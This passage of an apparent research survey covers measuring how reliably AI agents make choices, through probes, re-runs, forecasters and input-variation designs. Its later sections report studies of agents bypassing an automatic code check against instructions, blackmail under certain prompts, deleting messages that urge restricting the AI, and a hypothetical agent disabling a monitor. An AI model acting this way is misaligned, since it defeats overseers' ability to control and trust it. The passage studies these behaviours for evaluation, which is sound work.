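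Steering can also have little effect even when a probe works perfectly. Bianco and Shiller steered their model along the direction that separated pain from pleasure. Weak steering had almost no effect on the choice between 2 and 3. At the largest setting, the average logit difference rose from 1.25 to 2.19 when they steered one way and fell to −0.31 when they steered the other. Steering equally hard along a direction that directly favours the token "2" over "3" shifted the logit difference by 50 or more. The model's activations clearly distinguished pain from pleasure, but at that site the distinction had only a modest influence on the choice.

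A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. Cox and colleagues could partly decode the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, in advance, but steering hardly changed them. The probe might have found something that doesn't influence the answer, the model's later reasoning might have corrected the disturbance, or the steering method might not suit that model.

### Predicting success from an agent's actions

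A probe trained to predict whether a choice is correct can perform very differently from one trained to predict what the model will do. Kumaran read the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it answered a factual question. One probe predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the model would later stand by its answer or withhold it. The best probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. Calling either probe's output "internal confidence" would hide this difference.

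For agents, success usually depends on a whole series of actions. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested three small coding models on tasks in a Linux command line, a database and a Python interpreter, with up to ten turns per task. They built their action probe as follows:

1. Record the activations in the model's last layer at the final token of each action.
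2. Leave out the command that submits the finished work, and average the activations over the remaining actions.
3. Compress this average to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.
4. Train a classifier to predict success from those numbers, then calibrate its output.

They compared the action probe with three other scores. One is the average token probability over the run. Another, by Zhang, Xiong and Wu, uses 48 features of how the token probabilities change during the run. The third, like the probe, is based on activations, and measures how far the model's internal state moves between steps.

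| Score | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Average over nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.454 | 0.702 | 0.554 |
| Changes in token probabilities | 0.575 | 0.800 | 0.697 |
| Movement of internal state | 0.624 | 0.786 | 0.697 |
| Action probe | 0.650 | 0.842 | 0.761 |

The action probe performed best in eight of the nine combinations of model and environment. Its lowest score, 0.650, was for DeepSeek-Coder on command-line tasks, where the agent succeeded on only about 45 of 200, leaving few successes to learn from. The two methods that track changes over a run had the same average AUROC, although one used activations and the other only token probabilities, so activations weren't automatically better than outputs.

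Mammen and colleagues estimate that each reading from a trained probe takes less than 0.05 milliseconds. But training a probe requires access to the model's activations and hundreds of tasks with known outcomes, while measuring agreement between runs requires neither. The version they tested averages actions from the whole run, so its AUROC doesn't show how well it would predict failure before the agent's first mistake.

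Probes don't always rank answers better than a model's stated confidence does. For the smaller forecasting model in the study by Sarfati and colleagues, the two methods had almost identical AUROCs, 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence. The probe was much better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for stated confidence. With two other models, the probe was better at both ranking and calibration.

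Mammen and colleagues ran the agents at a temperature of 0 and compared the action probe only with scores from the same run. Their results therefore don't show whether the probe predicts success better than agreement between several runs would, or whether combining the two would help. Bouchard and Chauhan tested agreement on different models and tasks, so their results can't be compared directly with the probe's.

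## Re-runs and internal readings compared directly

An internal reading would be most useful if it could predict the results of repeated runs without anyone having to do them. Researchers have tested this by training models on the results of re-runs and by comparing probes with repeated sampling on the same questions. Most of these tests used factual questions, mathematics or judging tasks, so the results may not carry over to agents with tools.

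### Predicting how much answers vary

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy, the spread of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning. For each training question, they took these steps:

1. They had the model answer once, always taking the top-scoring token, and saved its activations at a chosen layer and token.
2. They sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed their semantic entropy.
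3. They labelled the entropy high or low, using the cutoff that best split the scores into two groups.
4. They fitted a linear classifier to predict the label from the saved activations.

For a new question, the probe needs only one answer, or none if it reads the last token of the question. Training it requires no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own answers.

On short answers, the probes distinguished high entropy from low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, and probes reading the model's internal state before the answer did only slightly worse. Some of the highest values, on biomedical questions, probably came from detecting yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for variation. A better test added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions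 of high entropy fell too, although its training questions had no such passages.

Kossen and colleagues also used the probes to detect wrong answers. On the kinds of question used in training, they did about as well as probes trained directly on correctness. On new kinds of question, their AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model, possibly because a model's activations encode its own uncertainty more directly than whether an answer matches the outside world. But semantic entropy from ten fresh samples detected errors better than either kind of probe.

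A later test was less favourable. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) found that a new probe, trained on graded labels instead of yes-or-no ones, substantially outperformed both earlier kinds on unfamiliar data. The test used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. This puts an entropy probe at a disadvantage, even if it ranks answers well, because it outputs the probability that answers vary, not the probability that one is wrong.

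Even a perfect entropy probe would miss mistakes that the model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With five samples per question, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes trained on correctness. Models repeat many misconceptions confidently, so their wrong answers varied only slightly more than their right ones.

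### Forecasting re-runs from a single run

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a model to read one run and predict how likely a re-run is to give the same answer. They ran OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, ten times on each prompt. If c of the n usable runs gave the same answer as the run in question, its label was

(c − 1) / (n − 1)

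Suppose the support agent refunds in eight runs of ten and escalates in two. Each refund run gets a label of 7/9, or 0.78, and each escalation run gets 1/9, or 0.11. The average label over the ten runs is 0.64, which is the pairwise agreement.

The forecaster is a copy of OLMo with an added component that outputs one number. Levy and colleagues trained the whole copy on factual claims, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems. They compared its predictions with predictions from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were given the same prompt, reasoning and answer but were not trained on OLMo's runs. The table shows the Spearman correlation between predictions and labels.

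| Task | Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Token probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.580 | 0.537 | 0.607 | 0.495 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.627 | 0.245 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| Word problems | 0.140 | 0.058 | −0.043 | 0.098 |
| All together | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 | 0.129 |

Across all tasks, the forecaster's lead was about 0.26, with an interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.36. With a second target model, Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.740, compared with 0.224 and 0.267 for the two readers. Most of the forecaster's advantage over the readers came from the logic puzzles. Claude did about as well as the forecaster on factual claims, and no method worked well on word problems.

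Reasoning that settles the choice before the answer begins would explain the low overall correlation for token probabilities. For example, an agent could be nearly certain of its answer in every run but choose different options across runs.

A forecaster can also raise its combined score by recognising which kind of task it has. A version given only the prompt scored 0.348, slightly more than either frontier model scored with the whole run. Adding the answer but not the reasoning gave 0.316, and adding both gave 0.568, so the reasoning contains useful information. Training only the added component and leaving OLMo's weights unchanged, which is closest to an ordinary probe, gave 0.475. Starting from random weights gave almost the same score, 0.477. Levy and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between them mean little.

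These labels are noisy, so no forecaster could reach a correlation of 1 with them. If a re-run repeats the answer with probability 0.85, a label based on nine other runs has a standard error of about 0.12.

The researchers estimate that each forecast used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that the frontier models needed. Training took under a day on four high-end GPUs. The labels were probably the larger expense, since 4,500 prompts at ten runs each require 45,000 runs. A company that used forecasts instead of nine extra runs per decision would make up for those runs after 5,000 decisions, but the forecasts would be less accurate than the re-runs.

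The savings depend on new decisions resembling the training data. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two of the three tasks and tested them on the third:

| New task | Before further training | After further training on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.242 | 0.539 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.005 | 0.438 |
| Word problems | 0.118 | 0.193 |

The further training was short, at most about 600 steps, but it required re-runs on the new task. Transfer was weak even within factual claims. A forecaster trained without numerical claims scored 0.311 on them, which was still better than GPT-5.4's 0.223 and Claude's 0.173. A support company therefore could not assume that a forecaster trained on refund disputes would work on delivery complaints.

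### Three ways for reasoning to fail

Re-runs from different points in a run can show why it failed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used them to sort the wrong answers that Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters gave to hard mathematics problems. They divided each run into steps of at least 400 tokens and generated 8 or 16 continuations, which they call rollouts, from each of about 60 percent of the steps. The share of a step's rollouts that reached the correct answer estimates V, the chance of success from that step.

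They then calculated the best chance of success still ahead in the run:

V*ₜ = the largest V at step t or any later step

A run becomes unrecoverable at the first step where V* is 0.1 or less. Suppose the success rates at successive steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0, 0.4, 0 and 0. The rate falls to 0 at the third step but recovers to 0.4 at the fourth, so the run becomes unrecoverable only at the fifth. This definition is close to Shen and colleagues' "point of no return", but uses a limit of 10 percent instead of 15.

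The researchers also trained a probe to predict from activations whether each run's final answer was correct. A wrong run counted as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50 percent chance of being correct. The table shows the three types of failure and how many the probe missed.

| Type of failure | When V* falls to 0.1 or less | Share of wrong runs, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
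| Beyond the model | From the start | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Spoiled by one step | Partway through | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | Never | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The probe was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. These results are compatible with the high miss rates because only 17 percent of the 8B model's runs were wrong. A probe that gave every run an 83 percent chance of success would be calibrated overall but would miss every wrong run.

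Harder problems and longer runs don't fully explain why the probe missed spoiled runs more often than near misses. After the researchers controlled for the run's length, the problem's difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success, the difference at 8B was still 12.5 percentage points. At 4B it was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance for a difference to count.

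This pattern would be a problem for a support company that used such a probe to decide which cases to run again. The probe would find about half of the near misses, where another attempt from almost any step might help, but fewer than a fifth of the runs that one bad step had ruined.

A probe with different training gave the opposite ranking. For wrong runs, it was trained to predict the success rates of the continuations instead of the final result. At 8B, the original probe scored a spoiled run above a near miss 76 percent of the time, and the new one did so 40 percent of the time. Both read the same activations, so a score read from activations depends on the probe's training as well as on the model. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the change in what the probe predicts caused the reversal, since a near miss by definition still has some chance of success late in the run. But the new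 probe could also use later steps when scoring an earlier one, weighted the steps differently and was trained on a different schedule, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

The researchers also tried to separate problems that were too hard for the model from problems where one bad step spoiled the run. A classifier that read a much larger set of internal features achieved an AUROC of 0.721 at 8B, compared with 0.666 for the best method without internal access. The classifier needs a finished run that is already known to be wrong.

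### Finding the step that spoiled the run

Probes were no better at locating the spoiling step than a simple rule that uses only the run's length. The rule picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through, because spoiling steps tend to come late. On 2,289 runs by the 4B model, it came within two steps of the right one 46.9 percent of the time. A probe trained to find the step averaged 46.3 percent and didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. The only probe tested at 8B, which predicts success rates, reached 42.9 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for the rule.

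The average of five of the 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two versions. The activations may therefore contain some information about the step that the run's length doesn't provide.

Searching with continuations came within two steps of the right answer 80.4 percent of the time and needed results from only 6.6 points per run. The comparison with the probes is unfair because the search used the same continuations that defined the right answer. A new set of continuations would probably agree with that answer less often.

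The labels were noisy. If a step has a 20 percent chance of success, eight independent continuations will all fail about 17 percent of the time, making a recoverable run look unrecoverable. For 84 of 815 runs, two sets of continuations led to different failure-type labels. The continuations were also limited to 4,096 tokens, although the original runs could use about 16,000, so some problems labelled as beyond the model's ability may only have needed more tokens. About half of the readings for the final step came from an earlier step because of an error in extracting the activations. The results are good evidence against these probes, but a better probe might still find the step.

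Success rates from partial runs can still be useful as training targets. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), Wang, Zuo and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at several points, made it answer repeatedly from each, and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model when the probe scored more promising points in its reasoning above less promising ones. On mathematics, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.1 percentage points, compared with 13.0 after training on correctness alone, and accuracy was nearly the same. The gap also fell on unfamiliar coding tasks, from 13.0 to 5.1 points, but by less than a point on logic and science. Unlike the rollouts of Subhnil and colleagues, these rates don't show what would have happened if the model had continued reasoning,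 because it had to answer immediately.

### The same number of human labels

A fair comparison should give each method the same information. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) did this with language models that judge which of two answers is better, giving each method 256 human labels and testing it with six judges on four benchmarks.

| Method | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
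| Judge's ordinary verdict | 56.8% |
| Average over both orders of the two answers | 60.0% |
| Prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position | 61.7% |
| Probe | 68.2% |

They also tested a majority vote over five sampled verdicts. On the two benchmarks where length was a misleading guide for the judges, the probe beat every method based on verdicts, including voting, by 17 to 21 percentage points. On the other two, it had almost no advantage. As with agents, voting can't correct a judge that usually picks the worse answer.

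Part of the probe's gain may have come from learning that shorter answers were better on those benchmarks. In a larger test on LLMBar, whose adversarial questions make the worse answer look better, 50 judges agreed with people 45.6 percent of the time, compared with 84.6 percent for a probe. With the influence of length and other surface features removed, the probe reached 68.6 percent, keeping about half of its advantage over chance, while a control with shuffled labels reached 50.7 percent. Across eight benchmarks, the probe helped more where length better predicted the human label, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It didn't help on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time.

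Whether a probe beats fine-tuning depends on the kind of fine-tuning. With 3,349 labels, a probe on a 24-billion-parameter judge agreed with people on 75.3 percent of test items, compared with 70.0 percent for the original judge and 65.9 percent after the researchers retrained all its weights. But they didn't tune the retraining recipe, and much of the loss came from one safety benchmark. In another comparison, where both methods used the same number of labels, training a small set of added weights raised agreement from 55.0 to 72.4 percent, while a probe reached 63.4 percent. A probe therefore takes little compute to train on a few hundred labels, but it may not be the most accurate way to use them.

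Neither repeated sampling nor probing reliably showed when to trust a person over a model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and model answers to 3,957 safety-related questions. Always choosing whichever source was right would have raised accuracy by more than ten points. For two commercial models, the researchers tried choosing between sources using agreement among five sampled answers, stated confidence and related scores. Across 260 combinations, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone, even when the researchers picked the best rule using the test results. Probes on a small open model gave no consistent improvement either. Because the sampling and the probes were tested on different models, the study doesn't show which works better.

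### When the two disagree

Repeated runs can't expose a mistake that the agent makes every time, but a probe trained on past outcomes may catch it. For example, three runs of the support agent might all choose a refund while the probe gives that refund a low chance of being right. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that token probabilities could in principle help in the same way, since a model may give low probability to an answer it consistently repeats.

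Suppose all three runs agree on 100 disputes but are wrong about 12 of them. If the probe flags nine of the 12 mistakes and 22 of the 88 correct decisions, then 29 percent of the flagged cases are wrong, compared with 4 percent of the rest. Having a person review the 31 flagged cases would catch three-quarters of the mistakes. A probe that missed mistakes as often as Subhnil and colleagues' probe missed spoiled runs would catch only about two of the 12. A company should therefore test the probe specifically on unanimous cases, because its overall AUROC may mostly reflect its performance on cases where the runs already disagree.

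If the runs split but the probe predicts success, the agent may be choosing between two acceptable actions, or the probe's prediction may reflect a prompt that only looks easy. Checking the outcomes of both actions would help distinguish these explanations. If the runs split but each run's final token is nearly certain, replaying from earlier steps could show where the reasoning diverges.

A disagreement between a forecaster and re-runs is different because both estimate the same quantity. If a forecaster predicts a 95 percent chance of another refund and only 11 of 20 re-runs give one, the forecast is almost certainly wrong. A series of such errors suggests that the cases have changed since training.

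A researcher can also combine the two kinds of estimate. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) feeds semantic entropy and a correctness probe's score into a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is wrong. The paper trains the probe and the regression on the same questions, which could give the probe too much weight, since probes usually perform better on their own training data. Fitting the regression on separate questions would avoid this.

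### Choosing a method

As Shi and colleagues note, most frontier models don't allow the internal access that probes require. For an agent built on one of them, repeated runs are often the only practical way to estimate a choice share. With an open model, the choice between repeated runs and a probe also depends on how many similar decisions the agent will face, because the probe needs the same amount of training for ten decisions as for ten thousand.

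| Method | Access and training labels | Runs per new decision | What it estimates | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Ordinary access, no labels | Often 10 or more | Choice share or agreement | Extra runs for every decision | Runs agree on an answer that an outside check rejects |
| Final-token probability | Token probabilities, no labels | 1 | Choice probability after this run's reasoning | Very little | Readings are near-certain, but runs end differently |
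| Semantic entropy probe | Activations, with about 10 sampled answers per training question | 1, or just the prompt | Whether answers would vary | Sampling answers for training | Fresh answers vary where the probe predicts agreement |
| Re-run forecaster | Model weights and full reasoning, with about 10 runs per training prompt | 1 | Chance that a re-run repeats the answer | Labelling runs and training a model | Forecasts stop matching re-runs on new tasks |
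| Correctness probe | Activations, with known outcomes | 1 | Chance that the answer is right | Collecting outcomes | Wrong answers get high scores, or a length rule does as well |
| Probe trained on rollout rates | Activations, with known outcomes and many continuations per training run | 1 | Chance of success from each step | Generating continuations | Predictions are no closer to new rollout rates than a constant guess |

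## Whether a repeated choice survives changed inputs

An agent that refunds a customer in 17 of 20 runs might still escalate if the customer worded the complaint differently. Repeated runs on an identical input measure repeatability, which is how reliably the agent makes the same choice. Stability is how well the choice survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as new wording, a different tool order, an added irrelevant detail or a reformatted tool result. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats the two separately, as consistency and robustness.

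Some input changes should alter the agent's choice. If the refund window is 30 days and the order lookup shows a purchase from 90 days ago instead of 10, the agent should stop offering a refund. An agent that offers one regardless of the purchase date is choosing consistently, but its choice is wrong for the 90-day-old purchase.

### Ten wordings, two agents

Suppose a researcher writes the same dispute in ten ways and runs two agents many times on each. A noisy agent picks option A in 80 percent of runs under every wording. A wording-sensitive agent always picks A under eight of the wordings and never under the other two, so it also picks A in 80 percent of all its runs.

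Let Y be 1 if the agent picks A and 0 otherwise, and let p_w be the probability of A under wording w. With equal numbers of runs per wording, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w

The average is the variance between repeated runs of the same wording, and the other term is the variance between wordings.

| | Noisy agent | Wording-sensitive agent |
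|---|---|---|
| Overall share of A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Variance between runs of the same wording | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance between wordings | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Chance that two runs with the same wording match | 0.68 | 1 |
| Chance that two runs with different wordings match | 0.68 | 0.64 |

A researcher who tested only one wording would find the wording-sensitive agent perfectly decisive, and more runs would only strengthen that impression.

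### A crossed design

To separate the two parts, a researcher needs several wordings and several runs of each. A crossed design also combines every wording with every version of the other inputs, such as the order of the tools:

1. Write the variants before sampling, and have someone check that they all call for the same decision.
2. Run every combination the same number of times, in a random order, from the same restored environment.
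3. Calculate the choice share for each combination.
4. Split the variance between wordings, tool orders, their interaction and repeated runs.

The interaction matters when the effect of one change depends on another. Suppose the support agent's refund shares are as follows:

| | Refund tool listed first | Escalation tool listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Formal complaint | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Casual complaint | 0.6 | 1.0 |

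The average is 0.8 in every row and every column, so neither the wording nor the tool order seems to matter by itself. But the four shares have a variance of 0.04, all from the interaction between wording and tool order. The other 0.12 of the total variance comes from differences between repeated runs of the same input.

Observed shares also differ by chance, which can look like a wording effect. With five runs per wording, the noisy agent's observed shares would have an expected variance of 0.16/5 = 0.032, or a fifth of the total, even though its true shares are identical. With 20 runs per wording it would be 0.008. The researcher should therefore subtract this noise:

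variance between wordings ≈ variance of the observed shares − (variance between runs) / (runs per wording)

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses a small crossed design. For each conflict in each simulated environment, the researchers ran the model ten times with the email tools listed first and ten times with the action tools first, 1,880 runs in total. Ten runs per order can reliably detect only an effect of roughly 50 percentage points or more in a single conflict, but pooling the conflicts can reveal a smaller effect that they share.

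### Repeatability and stability in the same agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties in 15 models, using 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. For repeatability, they ran each task five times on the same input, at a temperature of 0 where the model allowed it. For stability, they made three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task.
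- Tools and logins failed at random with a probability of 0.2.
- The tools' names and data formats changed.

The stability score is the accuracy after a change divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed, but the effect of paraphrasing varied substantially between models. All of the models had inconsistent success across identical runs.

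Larger models were generally more stable than smaller ones, but smaller models were often at least as repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. A company can't use stability as a substitute for repeatability, or the reverse.

The two scores would distinguish the agents in the earlier example. If A is the successful choice and the original wording is one of the eight that work for the wording-sensitive agent, that agent would have a repeatability score of 1 and a stability score of 7/9, or 0.78, over the other nine wordings. The noisy agent would have a repeatability score of 0.36 and a stability score of 1.

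However, the stability score compares average accuracy, so it can miss changes that cancel out. An agent that solves one half of the tasks as originally worded and only the other half after paraphrasing would score 1. The score's maximum of 1 also biases it downward, because chance drops in accuracy lower the score but chance gains above the original accuracy don't raise it. On 26 tasks, one extra failure in a single pass lowers accuracy by almost four percentage points.

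### How much of an order effect is noise?

In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested whether 18 models that accept both images and text change their answers when the same material is presented in a different order. They shuffled answer options, text passages, ranked documents, images, and mixtures of text and images, usually trying six orders per question. A question counted as a flip if its answers weren't all the same.

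Every model was affected. Averaged over the five kinds of material, the flip rate was 13 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 19 percent for ChatGPT 5.5 and 62 percent for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B. More capable models flipped less often, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between ability and flip rate.

These rates combine order effects with ordinary variation between runs. If a model, regardless of order, gives one answer with probability 0.97 and another with probability 0.03, six answers will not all match about 17 percent of the time. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore ran a control on two Gemini models at a temperature of 0, giving each question six times in the same order. The table shows the flip rates on two sets of medical questions.

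| Material | Model | Same order | Different orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| Images | Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Text passages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| Text passages | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% | 6 points |

Changing the order increased flips in all four cases, but in three of them the flip rate with the order unchanged was more than half of the total. On multiple-choice questions with shuffled options, the excess over the control made up 51 to 75 percent of the flip rate. The other 16 models had no matching control at a temperature of 0, and the Claude and OpenAI reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting. Comparing their flip rates with Gemini's could therefore confuse sensitivity to order with noisier sampling.

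A flip rate also has a ceiling, so subtracting the rate expected from noise gives only a rough estimate of the wording effect. Six runs of the noisy agent would disagree 74 percent of the time even with identical wording, which leaves little room for changes in wording to raise the rate. The variance split doesn't have this problem.

In one set of image questions, 52 of 70 referred to an image by its position, so shuffling could change the right answer. Paruchuri and colleagues removed those questions from their main analysis. Paraphrases also need checking, because a rewording that makes the customer sound less certain about the purchase date may give the agent a good reason to investigate further.

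The order of tool descriptions had no reliable effect when the request made clear which tool to use. Position bias could still determine the choice when more than one tool fits, as in a dispute that could justify either a refund or an escalation.

Prompting did not reliably reduce flips. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering lowered its flip rate on medical text from 30 to 18 percent. The same instruction raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 26 to 30 percent and had no effect on visual mathematics for either model. Models also flipped more often than their stated confidence implied, by 9 to 62 percentage points in a test of seven.

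### Changing many details at once

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applied the same idea to agents that act against their operators' wishes, for example by deleting messages that recommend restricting the AI. They varied 12 features of 11 simulated environments and tested 23 models. Twelve features with two settings each have 4,096 combinations, too many to repeat with every model and environment, so the researchers set the features at random and used a Bayesian regression model to estimate each feature's effect.

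Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they changed what an agent with its own goals would gain from misbehaving. These included whether humans were monitoring the agent and whether their goals conflicted with its own. The other six included the date of the scenario and explicit instructions not to do anything humans would disapprove of. According to UK AISI's summary of the work, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, strategic features explained about half of the changes in behaviour overall, and between 30 and 70 percent for many individual models.

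A conflict of goals multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10 percent to about 14 percent, or 50 percent to 60. Explicit instructions also had large effects. The half-and-half split depends on which features the researchers chose, as UK AISI acknowledges, so the effects of individual features are more informative.

### Investigating worrying behaviour

Suppose a company finds that its coding agent has disabled a monitoring program. Re-runs can show how often the agent would do it again, but even a rate of 100 percent wouldn't show whether it was trying to escape oversight or had mistaken the program for a cause of slow performance. Changing the inputs can help distinguish these explanations, because they predict different responses to the same edit.

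In *Model Incrimination*, Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda built six environments in which agents do something concerning for unclear reasons. They first read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations, then test those explanations, mainly by editing the prompt or environment and running the agent again. Because nobody knows the true cause, they look for several independent experiments that support the same explanation. They call this work model forensics.

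An earlier post by the same group, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, examines in detail an agent built on the Kimi K2.5 model that had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The agent sometimes added a warning to the email, which the researchers counted as whistleblowing.

| Version of the task | Runs with whistleblowing |
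|---|---|
| Original email to investors | 65% |
| Surveillance details replaced with routine content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several possible motives removed together | About 3% |
| Email to the board instead | 88% |
| Email to a reporter instead | 29% |
| Email to a regulator instead | 23% |
| Email to landlords instead | 11% |

Removing the ethical content had about three times the effect of any other single edit. But the agent was less willing to warn a regulator than an investor, which ethics alone would not explain. The researchers conclude that the recipient's financial stake in the company also matters.

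The causes also interacted. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on the original task but lowered the rate noticeably after the researchers had removed several other motives. Testing one edit at a time would have missed this, just as averaging the effect of tool order over wordings would hide the interaction in the refund example.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later post about the forensics work, warns that an edit can also mislead by removing only part of the suspected cause or by accidentally changing something else. Changing the recipient in the email task may have the second problem, because a regulator and a landlord differ in much more than their financial stake, and different things belong in an email to each.

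Changing an input in steps and predicting the trend can be more convincing than making a single edit. In another environment, Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a small change to a software library, but an automatic check blocked the save until the agent fixed many existing errors. In 13 percent of runs, the agent bypassed the check, against its instructions. If it was avoiding work, it should do this less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall steadily as the researchers reduced the number of errors.

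The researchers also considered whether the agent had misunderstood the task, so they asked the model about the situation in the third person. It never recommended leaving the errors in place, which counts against a misunderstanding. However, the model answered from a different prefix and may have reasoned differently during its own runs.

To test whether the agent was knowingly defying the user or just avoiding work, the researchers let it choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work. An agent hiding a workaround should prefer a narrow review, but the agent didn't choose one more often after cheating than after doing the job properly. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also noted that the test could have missed misalignment, for example if the agent recognised the test or was unwilling to cover up what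 it had done.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change how often alarming behaviour occurs. The post cites an experiment in which a prompt told Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction lowered the rate of blackmail from 86 to 18 percent, so the higher rate would be a poor guide to prompts without it. But the result doesn't show that the remaining blackmail was a mistake, or that the model had no aims of its own. An agent with such aims might also act on them less often when the prompt doesn't draw attention to them.

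### Automating the experiments

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe CHIVE, a system developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme that runs such investigations automatically. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects new answers after each, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
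4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma made a coding error that the investigator blamed on misleading parameter names. If the investigator is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and the system can test this directly. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured results of such tests more than the written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

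With 30 answers per version, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an edit's effect if the edit shifts a choice's share of the answers by about 34 percentage points from a starting share near 50 percent. When a study tests up to 15 edits, the one with the most striking result also needs a second test with new answers.

The researchers then used the experiments to test three tools that read a model's activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the target model's behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also query one of the tools five times. None of these versions predicted better than the version without a tool, across two target models and three families of predictor.

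The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but their output almost never included the claim that one caused the other. A reader could generally see both in the transcript already. This is fairly strong evidence against using these tools alone to explain a choice, at least for the mostly simple behaviours in the test. They may be more useful for more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which Anthropic investigates with similar tools.

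Training worked better. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of the experiments to train each of two Qwen models to predict how edits would change its own behaviour. Both models also became substantially better at predicting whether removing a misleading hint would change an answer, a kind of test that was absent from their training. A trained model could therefore suggest which edits are worth testing, though running them gives better evidence.

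### Is there a fixed motive to find?

One objection to model forensics is that sensitivity to context is the finding, not noise that hides a fixed motive. On this view, the experiments only show which prompts bring out which patterns of behaviour, and the 65 percent rate in the email task doesn't measure the strength of a motive in Kimi to expose wrongdoing. For example, the wording-sensitive agent's overall share of 0.8 doesn't describe its behaviour under any of the ten wordings, and ten other wordings could have produced a different share.

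*If we had a misalignment warning shot* takes seriously the related concern that a model might represent a belief at one token but not at another, or that one part of the network might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. There may then be no good answer to the question of what the model as a whole wanted.

The post responds by defining motivations as "simple, easy-to-describe factors" that help explain behaviour across many contexts. A motive in this sense doesn't have to produce the same action in every context. Laziness qualifies because it predicts more workarounds when there is more work to avoid. A tendency to warn people with money at stake could also qualify, even though it produces warning rates from 11 to 88 percent.

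This definition is reasonable, but it makes it easy to fit the claim to the results afterward. The researchers proposed the financial explanation after seeing how the rates varied by recipient. A stricter test would use that explanation to predict the rates before running the agent with new recipients, such as a bank considering a loan or a journalist who owns shares in the company.

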